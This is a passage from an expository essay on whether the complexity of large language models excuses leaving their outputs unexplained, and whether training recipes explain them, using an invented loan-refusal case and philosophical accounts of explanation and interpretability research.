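# Does a model's training procedure explain the model? Complexity, training and designers' reasons as explanations of large neural networks

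## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The parameters and the input together determine the output. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort documents run on such models, which have billions of parameters, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

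To make a large language model, engineers write a training procedure, run it on an enormous body of text and keep the parameters it produces. They can describe in detail how they made the model, but for most of what it does they cannot say how the parameters produce the behaviour. Some people conclude that such a system is too complex to explain, so nobody can fairly demand an explanation. Others conclude that the makers already have the explanation, because they know how they trained the model and why they trained it that way. Whether either view is right depends on what needs explaining and on what an explanation is.

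### From random numbers to a working model

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into four parts. The architecture specifies which simple operations the network performs, in which order, and with how many parameters. The data are the examples used in training. The task, or objective, is a formula that reduces the network's performance on the data to one number, the loss, which is low when the network does well. The learning rule consists of an equation for changing the parameters, a way of picking their starting values, and a few settings. Together, these four parts make up the training recipe.

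In its simplest form the learning rule is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

or, in symbols, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ). Here θ is the whole list of parameters, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry measures how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the others stayed put. The minus sign moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets how far to move.

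In a toy example, a network has a single parameter θ, which multiplies its input, and a single training example, with input 2 and correct output 6. The loss is the squared error, and θ starts at 1. The output is then 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so raising θ would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new θ is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. A few more steps bring θ very close to 3. The engineer chose the formula, the example and the learning rate, but never typed in the 3. With one parameter, it is easy to see why 3 is the answer. Training a language model applies the same kind of arithmetic to billions of parameters at once, where the gradient for each depends on the current values of the others, and nobody can check the final values by eye.

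The parameters start at random values. In the version Simon and colleagues describe, each parameter is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and engineers choose the curve's width. A number called the seed fixes these draws and other random choices in the run, such as the order of the data. With these starting values, a language model produces gibberish.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. *RLP* (2025), a paper on adding a reward for reasoning at this stage, describes the standard objective as next-token prediction, in which the model predicts what comes next from the text so far. The loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2, about 0.69 for 0.5 and zero for 1. Anything that improves the predictions lowers the loss, including grammar, facts about the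 world and arithmetic. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality set of instructions paired with responses. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them (human raters, a second model that imitates raters, or an automatic check), and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Each stage changes the same parameters, starting from where the last one stopped, so the recipe for a current model is a series of recipes with different data and objectives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements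 in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

Once a model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed, but its output also depends on the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, and on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deploying company places before it. The output also depends on chance, because the model returns only probabilities and separate software draws a token from them. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3, ten runs on the same file will give about three approvals. The company can switch the randomness off and always take the most probable token, though many do not. Bengio and colleagues also describe a technique in which models generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a chance draw early on can change the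 verdict.

| Ingredient | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Architecture, objectives, learning rate | Engineers choose them |
| Training data | Engineers choose sources and filters; nobody reads more than a sliver of the text |
| Starting weights, order of the data | Random draws, which the seed fixes |
| Final weights | The update rule, step after step |
| System prompt, sampling settings | The company that deploys the model |
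| Prompt | The user |
| Each token of the answer | Usually a random draw from the model's probabilities |

### Ms A's loan application

An invented case helps separate the issues. A bank uses a large language model to screen loan applications. The bank licenses the model from the developer that trained it and adds only a system prompt, which contains the bank's lending policy and an instruction to answer "approve" or "refuse". The policy has no rule about gaps in employment. The model refuses Ms A, who has a steady salary, no missed payments, and a fourteen-month gap in her work history. The bank's staff then review a few thousand past decisions and find that the model refused applicants with such gaps more often than otherwise similar applicants without them.

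At least three things here call for an explanation:

- Why can the model assess loan applications at all?
- Why does it tend to mark down gaps in employment?
- Why did it refuse Ms A rather than approve her?

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and it changes from one question to the next. The ability to assess applications is a general capacity, which the model has whether or not anyone applies for a loan. Marking down gaps is a tendency, a pattern in the model's behavior over many inputs. The refusal is a single output for one file.

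An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. The model might have the tendency and still have refused Ms A mainly because she asked for too large a sum, or because of an unlucky draw in a close case. A different model might assess applications just as competently and ignore gaps. Different people also tend to ask the different questions. Ms A cares about her refusal, a regulator about the tendency, and a researcher perhaps about the ability. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that people who call for explanations of AI often don't check what others mean by "explanation". A request may concern one decision or a whole trained model, and efforts to make a system transparent may target the entire model, its components or the training algorithm.

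### What may count as an explanation

Philosophers of science have no agreed definition of explanation, but some of their accounts fit a trained model well enough to be useful.

James Woodward's account ties explanation to intervention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, C is a cause of E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions as well as fit the facts. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law, with the facts about this wire, gives the actual strength of the field and the strength it would have had if someone had bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation,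 because repainting the wire would not change the field.

Under this account, we can test whether the gap in Ms A's file was a cause of the refusal by removing it, running the model again many times, and seeing whether the probability of refusal falls. If it does, the gap was a cause. The edit should change nothing else, which is hard to achieve because filling the gap with an invented job also adds an employer's name and perhaps more income. Woodward's test applies to the training recipe too. The developer could remove certain documents from the training data, train the model afresh and see whether the tendency remains, though retraining a large model takes far more time and money than editing a form.

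Woodward and others also care about how far a causal generalisation holds, which they call invariance. Hooke's law holds for a spring until someone stretches it too far. Similarly, "Gaps lower the chance of approval" might hold for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed, in which case it would explain less than it seemed to.

We can know that a factor matters without knowing how it produces its effect. A randomised trial can establish that a drug cures people and leave its mechanism unknown. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) hold in *Thinking about Mechanisms* that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a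 small space, bind to receptors on the second cell and alter its electrical state. A good description covers every step from start to finish. If it has the form A→B→C and nobody can say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation has a gap there. Machamer and colleagues had molecular biology and neurobiology in mind and left open how far their account extends.

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes how the parts of the trained model produce its output from the input. In Ms A's case, it would describe how many layers of arithmetic turn the dates on her form into a high probability for "refuse". Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that anyone with access to a network can give a complete explanation of it by listing every operation and parameter. They judge explanations by interpretability as well as completeness, and the list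 isn't interpretable because it is too complex for a person to understand. An origin explanation instead describes how training gave the model its properties.

Even a correct list of causes may fail to answer the question asked. *Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, starts from a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves why there is one in India rather than in other countries. A question that asks "why this rather than that?" is a contrastive question, and the "that" is its foil. Lipton holds that answering one typically means finding a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil.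 If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that late syphilis can cause. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's is still a cause of his paresis but does not explain why he contracted it and Jones did not.

Suppose the bank approved a Mr B, who also has a fourteen-month gap. Ms A's gap may well have contributed to her refusal, but it does not explain why the model refused her rather than him. The gap is a good explanation of why the model refused her rather than a Ms C whose file differs from hers only in its unbroken work history.

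"Why did it refuse Ms A rather than approve her?" is harder to answer because it involves no second applicant. Lipton admits that his rule works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, one in which the effect occurred and one in which it did not. He writes that we would really like to compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur, but for Smith nobody can observe that world. With a language model, the bank can get much closer to that comparison by keeping the weights, the system prompt and even the random draws the same, changing one line of the file, and looking at the result.

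Context also decides which answers are useful. Ms A wants to know what she could dispute or change before she applies again, while the developer wants to find something to fix. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude from research of this sort that explanations of automated decisions should be contrastive and selective, and should come in a dialogue with the person who asked.

### The two claims in dispute

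One claim is that when a model is too complex for people to understand, those who build and use it are excused from explaining its behaviour. A person can accept that a model is this complex without accepting that its complexity excuses them. Mittelstadt and colleagues, for example, think that the functions inside such systems "may well be too complex for humans to comprehend", and go on to ask what other forms of explanation could serve the people affected.

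Simon and colleagues write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and gradient, and they conclude that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity rather than opacity. They use "opacity" for what is out of sight. In a broader sense, a system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow what matters about how it works. A model can be opaque in this sense even to someone who has all its weights, and it can be more opaque to Ms A, who has no access to them, than to the developer's engineers.

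The other claim is that the training recipe and the designers' rationale, meaning their reasons for choosing the data, architecture, objective and training method, together explain the model. On this view, an account of how and why the developer trained the model adequately explains why it behaves as it does, and that account is short enough to read even though the model is not. The designers' reasons can also serve as a justification, which argues that the refusal was right or acceptable rather than explaining what caused it.

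The two claims do not support each other. If the recipe and the rationale explain why the model refused Ms A, then no explanation is missing and the bank needs no excuse. If they do not, it is still an open question whether complexity is a good enough reason not to give her an explanation.

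## Whether complexity excuses an unexplained model

Suppose Ms A asks the bank why the model refused her, and the bank replies that the model has a hundred billion parameters and nobody could possibly tell her. Written out as an argument, the reply goes like this:

- Nobody can survey the billions of weights that produced the refusal.
- What nobody can survey, nobody can explain.
- Nobody owes anyone the impossible.
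- So nobody owes Ms A an explanation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "explain" keeps the same meaning throughout. The premise about surveying is hard to dispute, but the other two are much weaker. Someone reading one weight per second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years to read a hundred billion weights, not counting the time needed to do any of the arithmetic. The training data are no easier to survey. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, estimated that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

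### Complexity and opacity

The number of parameters is the simplest measure of a model's complexity, but it is crude. A network with a hundred billion weights, all equal to zero, has as many parameters as a large chatbot, yet one sentence can describe its weights completely.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object, handles that case better. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. No general method exists for computing the length of the shortest program. Finding a short program proves that an object is at most that complex, but a failed search doesn't rule out a shorter one. Failing to find a shorter description of a trained network therefore doesn't establish the view some people hold that nobody can compress it into anything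 much shorter than its weights.

An explanation's complexity is distinct from that of the object it explains, so a very complex object can still have a short explanation of one of its properties. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three ways to measure an explanation's complexity: the number of things it posits, its length in bits given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

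A complex object also isn't necessarily puzzling. The telephone directory of a large city has no short description, since the numbers follow no pattern, but anyone can look up a name by reading one line. A neural network is harder to understand because a single output can depend on a very large share of the weights, and the effect of each weight depends on the others.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity as a relation between a process and a person, and most later philosophers start from this definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing about or justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements. Humphreys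 was writing about scientific simulations, and thought that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most of them.

San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity can shrink as a person learns more, but essential opacity limits how far a given person can reduce it.

The bank's argument works only if the model is essentially opaque, which depends on what counts as "relevant". If every multiplication inside the model is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to all of us. But suppose Ms A wants to know whether she would have got the loan without the gap in her work history. The relevant elements might then be the gap, the rest of her file and the probability of refusal with and without the gap, all of which the bank can find out. Humphreys leaves this open, writing that what counts as relevant depends on the kind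 of process. The philosopher Beisbart's definition fits Ms A's question more directly. Under it, a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The number of steps then matters only if it makes the reasons for an outcome hard to find.

Much opacity has nothing to do with complexity. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and states keep their systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and the mathematics of learning from many variables at once does not match the way humans reason. Only this mismatch could support the bank's excuse. If the bank won't show Ms A its system prompt, which is a page of ordinary English, it is keeping a secret. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the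 best strategy for making a system transparent varies with the circumstances. The bank's case shows why, since releasing the system prompt would end the secrecy but leave the mismatch.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* considers only the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access to a system, leaving aside opacity caused by secrecy or a lack of technical expertise. She divides transparency into three forms, and a system can have any one without the others.

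| Form of transparency | What a person knows | In Ms A's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Which algorithm turns inputs into outputs | The general procedure by which the model judges applications |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | How the layers and weights implement the procedure |
| Run | What happened in one particular run, with its hardware and data | Which version of the model, system prompt, file and random draws led to the refusal |

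A machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that the system learns. Engineers understand the learning algorithm well. For large networks, Creel writes, we do not know how the learned algorithm produces its result, so we lack functional transparency. Run transparency concerns what happened in a particular run. In her example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data stored on a balloon-borne telescope. Reading the program would not reveal the fault, but knowing the hardware and the data in that run could. The bank can get much of its run transparency by keeping good logs, which is hardly more difficult for a large model than for a small one.

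Creel also disagrees with Humphreys about what makes computation opaque. Humphreys stressed that computers work too fast for people to follow, and suggested that a person could in principle examine each step if the process were slow enough. Creel replies that even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards. Checking a large program could take longer than a lifetime. Even then, examining every part would not be enough to explain the system, because a person who finished might not understand how the steps interact or how much each one contributed to the result.

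### Explaining what nobody can survey

It isn't necessary either. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, or some 250 billion molecules for every weight in a hundred-billion-parameter model. Nobody has surveyed them. If someone heats a sealed, rigid bottle of air from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure nevertheless rises by ten percent, and the ideal gas law explains why:

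PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. With V and n fixed, P goes up in proportion to T. We can also use the law to work out what would happen under other conditions, such as in a bottle twice the size. The mechanism is that hotter molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, and we can describe it without tracking any particular molecule.

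A complete survey might get in the way of an explanation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg wrote that it would give you only "a mountain of computer tape", and you would still have to find the temperature in it. Sarkar draws the same lesson for neural networks from the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model flowing liquids and gases while ignoring their particles. He writes that knowing individual parameters may be unnecessary if they are at the wrong level of abstraction.

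The example of the gas shows that people can explain a system without surveying all its parts, so size alone does not prevent explanation. But a gas is unusually easy to explain because its molecules are nearly interchangeable and their differences average out. Shuffling the positions of all the molecules in the bottle would leave the pressure unchanged, whereas shuffling a language model's weights would make it produce gibberish. Training pushed each weight towards a value that works in combination with the others, and averages lose that information. The gas example is therefore not evidence that a network has anything like a temperature.

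Some questions about a large network do seem to have answers that ignore its individual parts, as the gas law does. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes "scaling laws" that relate a network's loss at the end of training to its number of parameters and the amount of computation and data used to train it. These are power laws that hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use them to predict a large model's loss before training it. A scaling law can help explain why a larger model predicts text better, but it doesn't explain to Ms A why this model penalises gaps in employment, just as the gas law doesn't explain why a particular molecule hit a particular spot on the glass.

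Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher attack the premise more directly in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They argue that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they apply to any other scientific phenomenon. One account treats an explanation as a deduction from laws and particular facts. The rules of the network's arithmetic, its weights and Ms A's file together entail the probability that the model gives to "refuse", so on this account they explain that probability. The deduction is too long for people to understand, but it is still an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think that researchers have confused having an explanation with understanding it.

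If Erasmus and his co-authors are right, the bank's premise is false as stated. This doesn't help Ms A, because the deduction is the same unreadable list of operations that Gilpin and colleagues called complete but uninterpretable. The bank can restate its premise to say that if nobody can survey something, nobody can explain it *in a way that a person can understand*. Erasmus and his co-authors can answer that too, because they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they allow the new one to be partial, approximate, or limited to a small range of inputs.

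Sarkar notes that an explanation must be short enough not to overwhelm people, so it has to leave out more detail as models grow. But leaving out detail does damage only when the detail would have changed the answer, so this limit doesn't necessarily support the bank. An explanation of the pressure in a bottle, for example, leaves out nearly all the detail and is still satisfactory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly say that how precise an explanation should be depends on what the person will do with it. Someone who must guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

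One well-known method, LIME, changes an input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model near that input. For Ms A, it might find that the gap pushed strongly towards refusal and her salary pushed against it. LIME doesn't use the model's weights, so it works however many there are. For the same reason, there is no guarantee that the weighted sum resembles the model's internal computation, and Sarkar reports that some researchers reject such methods on that ground. Rerunning the model without the gap would directly test whether the gap pushed towards refusal.

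Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists trying to understand something in the world through a model are limited mainly by a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than by the model's complexity. Medical research has established that the appearance of a skin lesion is related to cancer, so doctors can learn something from a network that classifies lesions even though nobody can follow its workings. No such evidence exists for a network meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and knowing more about its workings would not supply it.

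Her question is about understanding the world through a model, while Ms A's is about the model itself. The bank needs answers to both. If it discovered that the model refuses everyone with a gap of more than twelve months, it could explain the refusal clearly but would still not know whether people with such gaps fail to repay their loans. Kroll (2018) gives a similar example in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, where a credit model could easily learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll thinks a competent review should reject such a model however strong the correlation.

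Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, gives the best reason to think that networks differ from gases and glasses of water. He agrees that complexity is not the problem, since brains and large collections of molecules are complex too, but he sees two others. First, the features a network learns (the properties of the input that its internal numbers track) are hard to interpret, whereas an electron has a mass and a spin, and a molecule has a chemical formula. Second, researchers in a mature science can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the cell or the atom, while in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, how training proceeded, the data, or several of these.

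This is a better argument than the bank's, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Nguyen says that people lack suitable concepts, but people can sometimes find new ones. He leaves open whether a network's computations have any description short enough for humans to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they do. Under what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, they propose that networks that generalise (do well on inputs outside their training data) have learned algorithms that humans can understand.

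In partial support of their principle, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities in its data, and that wherever there is a regularity, a shorter description is possible. But a shorter description may not be an understandable one. As they point out, a zip file is shorter than the original document and much harder to read. They also allow that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, and in those cases there may be no neat algorithm to find. They present the principle as a conjecture, and only attempts to interpret actual networks can settle how often it holds.

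### What researchers have read from the weights

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024. Individual neurons in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second set of components to imitate part of the model's calculations, with units that are rarely active and more often correspond to something a person can name. They then ran a prompt, recorded which of these units influenced which others, and discarded the weak connections. The result is a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the next token.

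One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed units for Dallas activating units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". A diagram like this is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by replacing that model's internal activity for Texas with activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step about the state, at least on this prompt.

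Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the imitation is imperfect, and the diagrams do not show how the model selects which earlier words to draw information from. Anthropic also said that a person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file with a system prompt and several pages of documents is far longer.

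OpenAI tried building a model that would be easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a model did not need for one simple task. One such task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining part of the model was small enough to follow by hand. Some components detect a quotation mark and register whether it is single or double, and a later one copies that type from the opening mark to the end of the text.

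Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models with similar abilities. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is thousands of times fewer than a large chatbot has. Closing a quotation is also a much simpler task than judging a loan application. Still, this mechanism would have been much harder to find in a fully connected network of the same ability, so at least some of the difficulty of explaining networks comes from how engineers choose to build them.

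It can also be hard to tell whether an explanation drawn from the weights is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in their paper on evaluating explanations, describe two groups of researchers who studied how the same model performed an algorithmic task. Each group produced an explanation that looked valid, but the two explanations contradict each other. If this can happen with a toy problem, a plausible explanation of a commercial model deserves suspicion until someone has tested it by intervention. A mechanistic explanation in their sense also covers only the network, so it can account for the probability of "refuse" but not for the step from that probability to the verdict.

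These results undermine the bank's premise. Researchers have explained some, though not most, outputs of models that nobody can survey. The bank could not count on getting a mechanistic explanation of Ms A's refusal, because such explanations are expensive and partial, and published methods often cannot produce one. That is a serious practical difficulty, but the bank's excuse requires an explanation to be impossible.

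### Whether inability is an excuse

Even if the bank really cannot explain how the model produced its verdict, it may still owe Ms A something. It generally seems unfair to demand the impossible, but when people cause their own inability and could see it coming, we usually still hold them responsible, either for the original duty or for getting into a position where they cannot fulfil it. For example, a borrower who gambles away a loan still owes the money, and an accountant who burns the ledgers can't answer an auditor by saying that no ledgers exist.

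Kroll calls it a category error to treat inscrutability as a property of software, because people designed the software, chose to use it, and decided that it was fit for some purpose. He argues that they must have had reasons for that decision, which others can examine. He grants that methods that learn from data generally have mechanisms that are hard to understand. But in his view, a controller who applies these methods without considering what the result should capture has chosen inscrutability, perhaps out of laziness, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

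Kroll wants those in charge of a system to publish their assumptions, their design choices and the grounds on which they judged it adequate. He doesn't conclude that they must explain every output. Explanations of single outputs can turn into just-so stories that lend credibility to a bad system, and they can miss effects that show up only across groups of people. In aviation, engineers start from properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control produces the right movement of the aircraft. This may lead them to install several actuators, so that one can fail without loss of control.

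The bank could likewise state what the model is for, why it chose a language model, and what it assumes about the link between work history and repayment. It could also require that changing only the applicant's name never change the verdict, and publish the results of its tests. It could do all of this even though the model has a hundred billion parameters.

Kroll's proposal is a good answer to silence, but it doesn't fully answer Ms A. A bank could publish an excellent report on the model's adequacy and still not know why the model refused her. Kroll accepts this, since he doesn't think that an individual right to explanation solves the problem. His argument also fits general-purpose models awkwardly, because he writes about systems designed for a specific purpose. The developer of a language model did not design it to assess loans, so it is the bank that decides the model is fit for that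 job, and the bank knows much less about the model than the developer does. The bank's tests therefore matter more, because it has little else to rely on.

Often the bank could also avoid the problem by using a simpler model. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A short list of rules about age, sex and number of prior offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, offers a reason why simple models so often do as well. For many datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and the larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one.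 If several very different learning methods all reach about the same accuracy, that suggests the set is large.

Their evidence comes mainly from tabular data, in which each case is a row and each column has a clear meaning, such as income or number of missed payments. Much of Ms A's application would fit in such a row. A simple scorecard might start everyone at 40 points, add 25 for a steady salary and 10 for no missed payments, subtract 15 for a gap of more than a year, and approve anyone with at least 65. Ms A would get 60 points and be refused. Without the gap, she would have 75 and be approved. She could see that the deduction for the gap led to the refusal, and she could argue that it is unfair. If such a scorecard predicts repayment about as well as the language model does, the bank gave up an explanation for very little gain in accuracy.

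The argument does not carry over to language models in general. Nobody has a scorecard that writes a letter or summarises a contract, and the sparse transformers suggest that making a model readable takes a lot of computation even for small language tasks. But whether complexity is an excuse depends on whether the particular job requires a language model. If applicants send in letters and scanned documents, the bank could have a language model copy the facts into a table, ask the applicant to correct the table, and use a scorecard to make the decision. The model's reading of the documents would remain unexplained, but Ms A could at least spot a mistake in it.

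Sometimes a complex model is more accurate than one we can explain, and then there is a strong case for using it. Alex John London makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good evidence that these drugs help. London argues that when our knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. A patient who insisted on a more explainable but less accurate diagnosis would be putting their health at risk.

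This argument doesn't support the bank's excuse, because London accepts an unexplained system only when its accuracy has been verified. It gives no support to a model that nobody has properly tested, whether complex or simple. The argument is also stronger for medical diagnosis than for lending. A hospital can follow its patients and find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank that refuses Ms A never learns whether she would have repaid, so the accuracy of its refusals is much harder to check than that of its approvals. The patient and the doctor also want roughly the same thing, whereas the bank can profit from a model that rejects many good applicants, as long as those it accepts repay.

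An unexplained model hardly needs an excuse when the stakes are low. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from the systems that recommend films or complete their search queries, and he notes that explanations take labour, computation and the user's time. But this argument depends on the low stakes and would apply just as well to a simple recommender. Creel mentions that the lack of an explanation can also do harm, because doctors often distrust diagnostic systems that give no reasons and decline to use them, even when those systems would reduce errors.

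The bank's reply to Ms A also confuses what anyone could know with what the bank did. It may be true that nobody can explain the refusal, though a better method published next year may change that. Either way, the bank decided before Ms A applied to use a model whose refusals it could not explain. If full explanations were impossible then, the bank knew or should have known that, and had to consider whether such a model was suitable for lending decisions. Whether a court would agree is a separate question.

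Even if one kind of explanation is impossible, the bank is not excused from giving another. It can tell Ms A which information the model received, whether the gap made a difference, and whether the model tends to mark down people with gaps. If the bank cannot go further because its licence gives it no access to the weights, it is limited by a contract it signed rather than by the model's complexity.

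## The argument that the training recipe is the explanation

The developer of the bank's model has the weights and all the code that produced them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, hold that people understand such systems through the code. They wrote for neuroscientists, whom they wanted to study how brains learn and develop, but their case rests on artificial networks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

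- To understand a system in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
- Nobody has a compact description of a capable network's trained weights that could do the network's job.
- The architecture, the objective and the learning rule do have a compact description, in a few pages of code.
- So, at least for now, people understand these networks best through the way they learn.

The premise about the code is the easiest to accept. A program that trains a network to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines, partly because it calls on large software libraries, and students learn to read it in an ordinary course. Lillicrap and Kording support the premise about compactness mainly with their experience as practitioners. They find a short description useful because they can vary it and apply the variants to new problems. They accept that humans or other intelligent beings may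 yet find ways to make sense of things that have no compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording support the premise about the weights with two games. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, yet three rules are enough to avoid losing. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. A short list of rules would help a little, but the rules left off it would still matter a great deal, and people who tried to distil the game into instruction books have mostly failed. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is like Go because the world is full of particulars. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song has red ones, and no general principle yields those facts. A network that matches people has to store a great many such facts.

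They also concede that neither they nor anyone they know can say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, and that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They accept that most of the information in a working model comes from the data, which they call "non-communicable" because a listener who heard every image and label read out would still not grasp them as a whole.

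They therefore conclude that people understand the training code better than they understand the weights. This comparison is correct, but it doesn't show that the code explains why a network does what it does.

### How long the recipe is

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x) for an object x, gives "compact" an exact meaning. Running the training code on the data with a given seed produces the weights, provided that nothing else varies between runs. The shortest program that prints the weights therefore can't be much longer than the shortest descriptions of the code, data and seed put together:

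K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

The constant c covers the few instructions that join the pieces. It depends on the programming language but not on the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which holds for any deterministic computation f on any input x. The seed is needed because, as *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) points out, two people who train the same network separately must make the same random choices to get the same final model.

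Some illustrative figures for a large language model:

| Item | Assumption | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | One number | 8 bytes |
| Training program | | 400 KB |
| Final weights | 70 billion parameters at two bytes each | 140 GB |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens at about four bytes each | 60 TB |

The program is 350,000 times smaller than the weights, but it doesn't determine them by itself, since the same program with different text would produce a different model. With the text included, the recipe is over 400 times larger than the weights, so the weights themselves are a shorter description. Compressing the text would still leave the recipe much larger than the weights, because ordinary compression programs shrink English by a factor of perhaps three or four.

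Lillicrap and Kording knowingly leave out the data. They write that research papers offer "pointers to tasks and related data sources" and then document the architecture, loss function and learning rule. A pointer such as "public web pages up to 2024" is short. But they do not let descriptions of the trained network use pointers. They argue that no compact account of its computation could work, because a working account would have to contain all the facts stored in the network, such as those about balloons. If a recipe may point to a pile of data that nobody has read, a short account of the network may also describe how it stores and retrieves facts and point to the weights for the facts themselves.

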